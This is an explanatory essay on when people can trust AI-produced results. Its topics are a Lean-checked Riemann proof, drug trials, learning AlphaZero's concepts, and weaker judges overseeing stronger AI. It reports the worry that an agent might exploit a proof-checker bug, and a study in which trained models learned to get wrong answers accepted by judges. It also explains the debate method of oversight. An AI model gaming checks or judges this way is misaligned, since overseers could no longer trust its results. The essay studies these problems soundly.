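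Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof usually takes months. For this one, the independent checker con-leche took three minutes and fifteen seconds on a large machine, and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, and Claude also helped to write the proof. He published the files with instructions, so anyone who doubts that the checks were independent can repeat them without using any AI.

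### What people still have to trust

Lean's kernel is software, so it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that several turned up in the kernel and in other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding bugs. Lean's developers therefore recommend running an important proof through more than one checker. Programmers have written these checkers in different languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

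Using several checkers offers less protection against a flaw in Lean's logic, because checkers that correctly apply the same bad rule would all accept the same false proof. Breitner built con-leche to address this, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Almost all of modern mathematics already relies on set theory, so a mathematician who trusts con-leche takes on little new risk.

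Some people also worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner considers this theoretical because he has never seen an agent try it without being asked to. In Alpöge's case, the agent would have had to exploit a flaw shared by many different checkers, including ones that have been proved correct.

The newsletter Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but even a perfect checker can mislead people if the theorem doesn't mean what they think it means. A person therefore still has to check what the theorem stated in Lean means.

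In an example from Buzzard's guide, someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* of 3 or more, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody will be able to prove the statement, and whoever wrote it will probably find the mistake.

A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *a* to be larger than *c*, the statement would be true and a schoolchild could prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement carefully would notice that it wasn't Fermat's theorem.

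The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was fairly easy to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the whole claim sits in two of the 175,187 files. It uses definitions that mathematicians had already studied. Other theorems have statements that are much harder to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

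He thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is good evidence, since most wrong definitions would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against definitions that make the theorem too easy to prove. So mathematicians can rely on a proof they don't understand, as long as somebody understands what it proves.

### After the verification

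On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written more than 900 pages without AI. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, and Datta reports gaps in its logic. Although a person wrote it, for now it gives mathematicians much less reason to believe the hypothesis than the code does. If Masullo can fill the gaps, they will have a second proof, which at least its author understands.

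This comparison makes sense because mathematicians don't normally check every step of a long proof. They often follow the main ideas and trust the author or the referees with the rest. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, describes a striking difference between how mathematicians define a proof and how they use one. A proof checked in Lean comes closer to the definition than most proofs published in journals.

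Alpöge's proof also became shorter quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version and has been writing an account of the ideas with help from several AI systems. By 22 November his account was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on the core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

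People can therefore already describe the plan of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into three parts:

1. Arithmetic shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a ceiling, slightly above the square root of the number you count up to, throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push those sums through the ceiling, so there are no zeros there.
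3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each relevant zero on the left of the line with one on the right. There are none on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that a central idea of the proof is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A simple case shows why this is useful. If a whole number is divisible by 1,000 and lies between 0 and 999, it must be 0. A reader can understand this idea and still be far from able to defend each step. Two much longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are meant to fill in the details, but both were produced with heavy use of AI, and at the time of Root.cz's report nobody had completed an independent human review.

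Mathematicians could use the result before any of these expositions appeared. Every theorem that assumed the hypothesis now rests on a proven one, whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis holds. But the ideas in the proof are less useful until people can follow them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Machines may be able to build on the proof before people understand it. On 29 November Axiom announced that it had extended the method to further functions. But its version takes three published theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

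The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. It requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has to settle who deserves the credit as well as whether the theorem is true, so the delay doesn't reflect badly on the proof. James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, which is a reasonable complaint from someone who values understanding for its own sake.

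### A proof that people planned

The four-colour theorem was the earlier test of whether mathematicians would accept a proof too long to check by hand. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. In 1976, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs a fifth colour, took the smallest such map, and derived a contradiction. They drew up a list of local arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that if four colours are enough for a certain smaller map, they are enough for the original too. Four colours must be enough for the smaller map, because it is smaller than the smallest exception, so they are also enough for the original, and no exception exists.

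People designed and understood the strategy behind the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, but they had to trust a program that nobody had formally verified. Georges Gonthier did not produce a formal proof until 2004, according to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*. The Riemann proof came with a nearly complete check but no plan that people could readily follow. Mathematicians deciding only whether to believe the theorem were in a better position in November 2026 than in 1976.

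Formal checking used to give people some understanding of a proof, because they had to translate each step into code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove one small piece. None of them had to understand the whole proof, but someone had worked through each finished piece.

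People no longer have to formalise proofs themselves, because AI can write them in a form that a computer can check. Hales's theorem about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work to formalise, in some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its system had generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Mathematicians had long understood the proof of that theorem, but the same methods work for proofs that no one has understood.

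### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, though press counts differ slightly (706 in Understanding AI and 719 in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). Fewer than half came with any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Some of the code also covers less than readers might assume. According to Buzzard's guide, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a different result that Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who can't follow the paper might see the code and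 believe that a machine had checked the conjecture.

That leaves about 250 papers, roughly a third of the release, whose code at least states the main result. For many of them, nobody had yet worked through all four questions when Buzzard wrote, though he had no particular reason to expect failures. Still, "checked in Lean" applies only to one exact statement, and people should rely only on the part of a paper that the statement covers. We can't infer from the three retractions how many of the other papers are wrong, because most of them have had few careful readers.

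### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors can rely on clinical trials to test a drug that no one fully understands, which is how they came to trust lithium and metformin. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or a comparison treatment. If the groups are large enough and one does clearly better, the drug is probably the reason, however it works in the body.

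A trial measures a drug's total effect on patients, and an explanation of how the drug works can wrongly predict that effect. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The reasoning was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo, so doctors who trusted the explanation had been harming people.

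Trials have blind spots of their own, and one is *rare harms*. If *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a certain harm, the true risk could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

at the usual 95% level of confidence. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people can therefore rule out only risks greater than about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. The chance that none of the 3,000 develops it is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the trial will probably miss it. If ten million people later take the drug, about a thousand of them will have liver failure.

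Patients may also take lithium under new conditions. The kidneys remove lithium from the body, so a patient who becomes dehydrated or starts certain blood-pressure pills can build up a poisonous dose. A trial in otherwise healthy people might never reveal this. Doctors can predict it because they understand how the kidneys handle lithium, even though they can't say exactly how it steadies a patient's mood. A partial explanation may be enough to prevent serious harm, as long as it covers the part that goes wrong.

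Delayed effects are the hardest to catch. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. Researchers could test within months whether it worked, and a controlled trial in the 1950s found that it didn't. The drug also caused a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, often in their teens or twenties, which researchers couldn't discover until the daughters had grown up.

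Regulators reduce these problems by collecting reports of harm for as long as people take an approved drug, and by withdrawing it if necessary. An AI-designed drug with no known mechanism would need this monitoring at least as much as lithium did.

### When testing can replace understanding

People can reasonably rely on a result they don't understand when they can state the claim exactly, test it easily and repeatedly, and undo the consequences if it is wrong. The Riemann proof meets these conditions. The claim fits in a sentence, the checks take minutes on a large computer, anyone can repeat them, and mathematicians can withdraw the theorem and whatever depends on it if somebody finds a flaw. A drug such as metformin meets the conditions less fully, since trials are expensive and some harms to patients are permanent. But doctors can observe thousands of patients and stop prescribing the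 drug if problems appear.

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a policing plan that will make it safer. Nobody can say exactly what "safer" means. If the city measures it by recorded crime, a plan could succeed by making people too frightened to call the police, which would leave residents worse off. To detect this, somebody would have to know how the plan reduced recorded crime.

The gravitational-wave detectors designed by AI are very expensive to test fully. Calculations of their sensitivity assume that the mirrors and lasers behave as the model predicts, and the only complete test is to build one. Before paying for that, a funder would want to know which features of the design matter and which might fail in practice.

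A government that follows an AI system's advice during a nuclear crisis can look at how the system did in simulations or smaller disputes, but the crisis itself happens only once, and the particular leaders involved may react in ways the simulations didn't include. If war doesn't follow, officials still won't know whether the advice was good or they were lucky.

A *gene drive* fails the test of *reversibility*. It is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because far more than half of an animal's offspring inherit it. Scientists could use one to wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria, and an AI system might design one that works perfectly in cages. But once the mosquitoes were released, nobody could be sure of removing them from the wild. People would have to work out beforehand what else the release might change, which means finding out, among other things, which animals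 eat the mosquitoes and whether the drive could spread to other species.

In these cases, understanding helps people predict the results of things they can't safely or affordably try. Those predictions can still be wrong, as the heart drugs showed, and a government given a confident explanation might take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. But where testing can't settle the matter, having other people criticise an explanation is often the best remaining way to find a mistake.

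People can also change the project so that they learn more from tests. The city could try its policing plan in one district and ask residents whether they feel safe reporting crimes. Physicists could build a small version of the riskiest part of the detector. Biologists could use a gene drive designed to die out after a few generations and release it first on a remote island. These trials take time, so a laboratory racing its competitors will be tempted to skip them, especially when the AI system has been right every time before.

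## Can people learn concepts that a machine formed?

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari could check their detector designs by calculation, but after half a year of study they still didn't know why the designs work. They may have needed more time, an idea that nobody had taught them, or a better brain than any person has.

A machine's result can be hard for people to understand for three reasons. It can be too long. Someone who read a proof of 17 million lines at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years to finish. It can also rest on unfamiliar concepts. A doctor in 1800 couldn't have followed a note about bacteria that resist penicillin, but a patient teacher could have explained it to him. Finally, it might use concepts that no human mind can hold, just as a cat can't be taught what a mortgage is. Only the third would be a limit in principle, because people can overcome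 length with time or a shorter version, and unfamiliar concepts with teaching.

When physicists fail to learn a concept from a machine, there may have been nothing to find, and the failure alone may not show this. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them step by step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a simple rule. The network predicted the simple parts of the pattern but got the complicated parts only roughly right. One network's failure doesn't prove that no shortcut existed. But if a design works only because thousands of details happen to fit together, there may be no short explanation for a person or a machine to grasp.

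### Reasons to expect a limit

Philosophers argued about the limits of human concepts long before AI made the question practical. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel starts from realism, the view that the world is the way it is whether or not anyone can think about it. If realism is right, we have no reason to assume that our minds can grasp all of the world. Nagel points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand relativity, even though it is true. Other beings could likewise understand things that we can't.

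Nagel's comparison shows that a limit is possible, but not where it lies. We know about the nine-year-olds' limit because other people understand what they don't. Nobody understands the detectors better than the physicists do, so we can't identify a limit for them in the same way.

Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that people can't form a concept of whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never arrive at that property. We know consciousness through introspection and the brain through perception, and neither shows us what links them. Scientists do form concepts of things they can't perceive, such as electric fields. But McGinn thinks they do so only to explain what they perceive, so studying the brain will lead them to other physical concepts and never to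 a concept of that link.

That last step is doubtful, since nobody can list in advance the concepts scientists will come up with. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument depends on what is peculiar to it. A gravitational-wave detector is made of things like mirrors and lasers, which physicists already have concepts for.

Nicholas Rescher argued in *Extraterrestrial Science* (1985) that intelligent aliens would have a different science from ours, even under the same laws of nature. Their senses, needs and surroundings would lead them to ask different questions and classify things differently. A species in a dark ocean might know a great deal about pressure and have no astronomy.

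AlphaZero is a better test than AI systems that learn from human writing, which are much less alien. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the program's network represented. A machine can therefore learn without human examples and still form some of the concepts people use. A machine that taught itself chemistry might have less in common with us, because chess is a narrow domain with a single goal.

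Thomas Kuhn is the usual source for the claim that scientists can't fully translate one another's theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he called such theories *incommensurable*. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, so their word "planet" has no exact modern equivalent. But Kuhn learned to read old science, and he later stressed that a historian can learn a language she can't translate into her own. His cases therefore show people learning unfamiliar concepts through study.

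### Reasons to doubt it

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues that we can't make sense of a way of thinking that is wholly closed to us. To treat a creature's noises as a language, we have to work out what it means and what it believes, which we can do only by assuming that it agrees with us about a great deal. We would have no reason to think the creature was speaking if we could translate none of its noises, and if we could translate most of them, the remaining differences would look like ordinary differences of opinion. Davidson added that Thomas Kuhn had described supposedly untranslatable older scientific theories in modern language.

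This argument is convincing against the possibility of a mind completely different from ours, but weaker against the possibility of one that shares our everyday concepts and has others we can't reach. Nagel's nine-year-olds could talk with a physicist about everyday things without being able to understand the physics. AI also provides evidence that doesn't depend on translation. We can calculate that an AI's detector design is better than ours, which gives us some reason to think there is an idea in it before we can say what the idea is.

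In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, and so can a person with pencil and paper. If some other being could understand more than we can, its advantage would have to come from speed or memory, and machines can give us more of both. Deutsch thinks that believing some explanations are beyond us for any other reason amounts to believing in the supernatural.

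Limits of time and memory weaken this claim more than he acknowledges. Suppose a network performs a billion multiplications to choose a chess move. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 300 years without sleep. She could give the arithmetic to a computer, but she still wouldn't understand why the move was good. She might not understand even after doing all of it by hand. John Searle made this point with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese.

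Deutsch could reply that a list of multiplications isn't an explanation, and that people can take in a real explanation one piece at a time. Mathematicians do this when they learn a lemma, a small theorem on the way to a larger one, and then use it without recalling its proof. His claim depends on whether every explanation breaks into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind. Krenn and Champion think some may not. They argue that people look for simplified models because our memory and speed are limited, so a system with other resources might develop models beyond our abilities. No one has settled this by argument, but researchers have begun to test how much people can learn.

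### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran the most direct test, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero's network turns each board position into thousands of numbers. The team treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, so every position has a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found and selected concepts in three steps.

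1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction *v* on which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected one at every step *t*, or *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*), where *z* stands for the network's numbers. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the sign. They preferred directions that used few of the numbers.
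2. They tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

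About seventeen of every thousand candidates would remain. The last step shows only that AlphaZero's games express the idea better than the sample of human games does, so a person may still have had the idea before.

The grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

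| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they got 13 answers right out of 52 at first and 24 out of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black could attack it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king and lets White later give up the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the teaching and two of four new ones afterwards.

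These results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues had no comparison group of players. The grandmasters may have learned that strange moves were often right in this experiment and started looking for them. The team admits this possibility but thinks it is less likely for players who routinely look for hidden ideas. They controlled for a similar problem with the AI student by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could do the same with people by showing half the players solutions to unrelated positions.

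The grandmasters may also have learned to use ideas they couldn't state. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for the bishop concept have in common. A player who can apply a concept but can't state it would struggle to defend it or notice where it fails, so she understands it only partly.

The experiment also doesn't show whether there are concepts that people can't learn. The selection removed any concept that the AI student couldn't learn from examples or that the network doesn't represent as a simple direction. If AlphaZero had concepts that no person could learn, they would probably have been among the discarded 97.6%, along with many that were useless or applied to only one position.

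### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. During the match it played a move that it calculated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. A year later Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a newer version. "Not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go," he said, as quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

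Human players then got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They concluded that AI may have improved the players' decisions, and that the improvement coincided with more moves that nobody had played before.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that make AI a more likely cause. In one, the quality of play was fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with younger players gaining more. In the other, Go players with access to the engine improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army who had no access didn't. This difference weakens the argument that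 everyone was getting better at Go anyway.

Some of the gain may come from imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched AI moves much more often since 2017, which might mean players copy the AI's solutions. A player can memorise a good opening without understanding it. Researchers could check this by comparing players in unusual positions, where memory doesn't help.

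People also remain far behind AI at Go. No human player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Under the standard rating formula, even a player rated 3,900 would win only about one game in 1,600 against it. We can't tell how much of this gap comes from concepts people haven't learned and how much from calculation they can't do quickly enough.

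### Ideas that people overlook

A machine may find something that people could easily understand but wouldn't have tried. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this that had 1,155 participants and a comparison group.

Each player made ten moves through a network, and each move won or lost points. Someone who always took the highest-scoring move available could win 200 points each time, or 2,000 in total. Accepting three losses of 50 points opened up moves worth 400, for a total of up to 2,650. A program found this strategy after about five minutes of training. Only one of the 600 people in groups without a program found it.

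In fifteen other groups, programs took three of the eight places in the first generation. Later generations were all human, and each person saw the previous generation's scores and chose one of its members to learn from. In nine of these groups, people used the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, some people learned it, but people eventually stopped using it. Between about 30% and 50% of the people in these groups also described the strategy in writing, so many had done more than copy the moves.

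Accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is a familiar idea that people use when, for example, they pay for a course. The experiment shows that people can adopt a good idea they had overlooked, provided they can see that it works. The strategy also had to be simple, because people in pilot experiments couldn't learn strategies that required long and precise sequences of moves.

Research rarely comes with a score after ten moves, so good ideas are harder to spot. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to search for them directly, looking for research directions that make sense but that current scientists are unlikely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 reusable ideas. One model scored how well three ideas would fit together in a paper, and another scored how unlikely existing researchers were to combine them. They ranked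 all 3.35 million sets of three by

0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unlikeliness

A combination that scores 1.5 for coherence and 0.5 for unlikeliness gets 0.8 overall. One with the scores reversed gets 1.2, so the search ranks the stranger idea higher.

To test the method, the team built it using only papers from before 2025 and checked whether it could pick out combinations that appeared in 2025. When it selected less than 1% of the candidates, it found these combinations about 36 times as often as chance would. For strictly new combinations, the best figure was only about three times chance. The test counts only ideas that somebody went on to propose, so it can't show whether ideas nobody would have proposed are any good. Everything the method combined also came from human papers, so people already have the concepts they would need to follow the directions it suggests, though the directions themselves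 may be unfamiliar.

### Experiments that took weeks to understand

Krenn's work on quantum physics is closer to the case that worries people, because his programs find experiments that no physicist had been able to design. In 2017 one of the programs led his team to a new way of producing *entanglement*, a link between particles that makes their measurement results depend on each other. The team usually needed weeks to understand the physics behind such a design.

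A machine's solution to a problem people couldn't solve may not contain ideas that people can learn from, although Krenn and Champion believe it must. A program might solve the problem by adjusting hundreds of settings until they happen to work together, and then the settings may be all there is to know. But Krenn's team has found general ideas often enough to justify looking for them.

Their program Theseus, introduced in 2021, makes the ideas easier to see. It represents an experiment as an abstract graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes whatever the experiment can do without. People can usually understand the remaining graph right away. Theseus solved a problem about entangling particles that each have two possible states, and the team immediately saw why the solution worked and extended it to particles with more than two states.

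Looking at a diagram thus replaced weeks of work. People had not become more capable, so at least some of the difficulty had come from the form of the answer. The same might be true of the gravitational-wave detectors, but Theseus is used for quantum optics, and a good way of drawing one kind of experiment may be useless for another.

### True explanations and satisfying ones

Krenn and Champion would like to build a "Teacher AI" that explains discoveries, whether its own or another system's. It would answer questions, draw diagrams, invent new examples and set exercises to test what the student had learned. They know of no practical effort to build one. They point out that we don't examine a colleague's neurons to find out what she knows, so we may not need to look inside a machine either. Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, but they still taught the grandmasters by example.

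People may accept an explanation because it feels right. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. A Teacher AI that learned to leave its students satisfied might give them a simple but false explanation, and they would have little reason to complain.

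Exercises can expose a false explanation if the system teaching the concept doesn't choose all of them. Suppose the system tells a physicist that a new detector is more sensitive because one mirror sends light back through the instrument. She could write down what should happen if that mirror were less reflective, then run an independent simulation. If the sensitivity hardly changes, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. She should also try changes for which a rival explanation predicts a different result, because a false explanation can get the easy cases right.

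An explanation could pass these tests without being completely true. Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's replaced, predicts the paths of most planets extremely well but gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. A simplified explanation can still be useful if people know where it stops working. Explanations are much harder to check when no independent simulation exists. For example, a historian can't test an AI's account of why an empire fell by removing one cause and running the century again.

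### Living on the crumbs

In 2000 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published a story in the journal Nature, "Catching Crumbs from the Table". It takes place twenty-five years after ordinary humans last submitted original research for publication. Genetically modified "metahumans" with far greater mental abilities now make the discoveries. Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest interpret what the metahumans find. Krenn and Champion, who retell the story, believe we are about to enter such a world.

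Interpreting someone else's result can be research. In 1949 Freeman Dyson showed that Richard Feynman's diagrams and Julian Schwinger's very different equations expressed the same theory of light and matter. Many physicists could use the diagrams only after Dyson had explained them. Krenn's team likewise learned something new when they extended Theseus's results.

But if the machine already had the explanation and could teach it to anyone who asked, a person who learned it would be a student, however difficult the lesson. Krenn and Champion ask what would motivate scientists in that position. Some would be happy to go on learning, like the many people who study physics with no hope of discovering anything. Others became scientists to be the first to find things out. The consolation in Chiang's story is that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible. That could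 make these scientists proud of their ancestors, but it wouldn't give them anything to do.

Whether interpreters could keep up depends on how many ideas underlie the machines' results, and there may be far fewer ideas than results. Someone who understands one principle can understand a dozen detector designs that rely on it, but if each design relies on its own trick, a team that needs four weeks per design could explain only thirteen a year. Good teaching would help, but even someone who masters a new concept every week for forty years will learn only about two thousand. Ten thousand scientists could cover far more by learning different concepts, but then there might be nobody to notice when one of them had misunderstood.

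## Can a weaker judge assess a stronger researcher?

People who can't keep up with an AI system's ideas may still have to judge its work. If the work is a formal proof, Lean can check it, but most research has no such checker. The system might write a ten-year plan for developing a malaria vaccine, an argument that a new AI model is safe to release, or a forecast of how a carbon tax will affect unemployment. Somebody has to decide whether to act on such work long before events show whether it was right, and that person may understand the subject far less than the system does.

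### Why approval rewards what looks right

A funder who reads the vaccine plan can't tell whether the vaccine will work, so her approval depends on how good the plan looks. When the researchers are human, how good their work looks is a fairly useful guide to how good it is. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* (February 2026), Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician also tends to write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. AI systems are better at sounding right than at being right, and "they will always look convincing". Tao was talking about proofs, and he thinks that forcing AI to write them in a formal language would solve most of the problem, but nobody can do that with a vaccine plan.

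Training can make the problem worse. Developers often improve an AI system by having it produce many answers, letting a judge score them, and adjusting the system to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the system will produce that kind more often.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this by training two small language models on school maths problems, with other models judging their answers without seeing the correct ones. With one small judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 2%. With the best judge, the share accepted rose from 47% to 58%, and the share that were correct ended where it had started. Even this judge accepted a solution that wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

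Wang wanted to know whether the damage depends on the capability gap between judge and model or on the judge's own ability. Models fooled judges less thoroughly when the judges were good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In two comparisons planned in advance, the model fooled its judge sooner in the pairing where the judge had the larger lead, the opposite of what we would expect if the damage depended on the gap. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations. In eleven of them the judge was at least as large as the model, and in the twelfth the judge was smaller but could solve about as many problems. We can therefore learn little from these results about a judge far less capable than the researcher.

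### Letting two systems argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the judge some help from a second system that is as capable as the first. A debate works like this:

1. Both systems see the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements. Each tries to expose the weakest point in what the other has said.
3. They stop when they reach a point so small that the judge can settle it.
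4. The judge names a winner, and whatever one system gains, the other loses.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to check one fact about passports instead of comparing all the places she might visit. The method depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

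A debate can also catch a small error in a large calculation. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by testing whether it is prime, without counting all the primes herself.

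Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to show how much debate could help a weaker judge. They assumed a judge who works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time she needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. On her own, she can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives her a solution to check, she can handle the larger class NP. If she watches a debate, she can decide every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

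The proof relies on the fact that any question in PSPACE can take the form of a debate:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

If Alice's answer to the question *q* is true, she can open with a statement *x*₀ and counter any reply from Bob (*x*₁) with a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* rules in her favour. If her answer is false, Bob can always win.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never misjudges the final point. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the honest debater may need an exponential number of steps. They designed debates that need only a polynomial number, but the debaters have to write out the whole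 argument in a form people could judge, which cancels much of the reduction in work.

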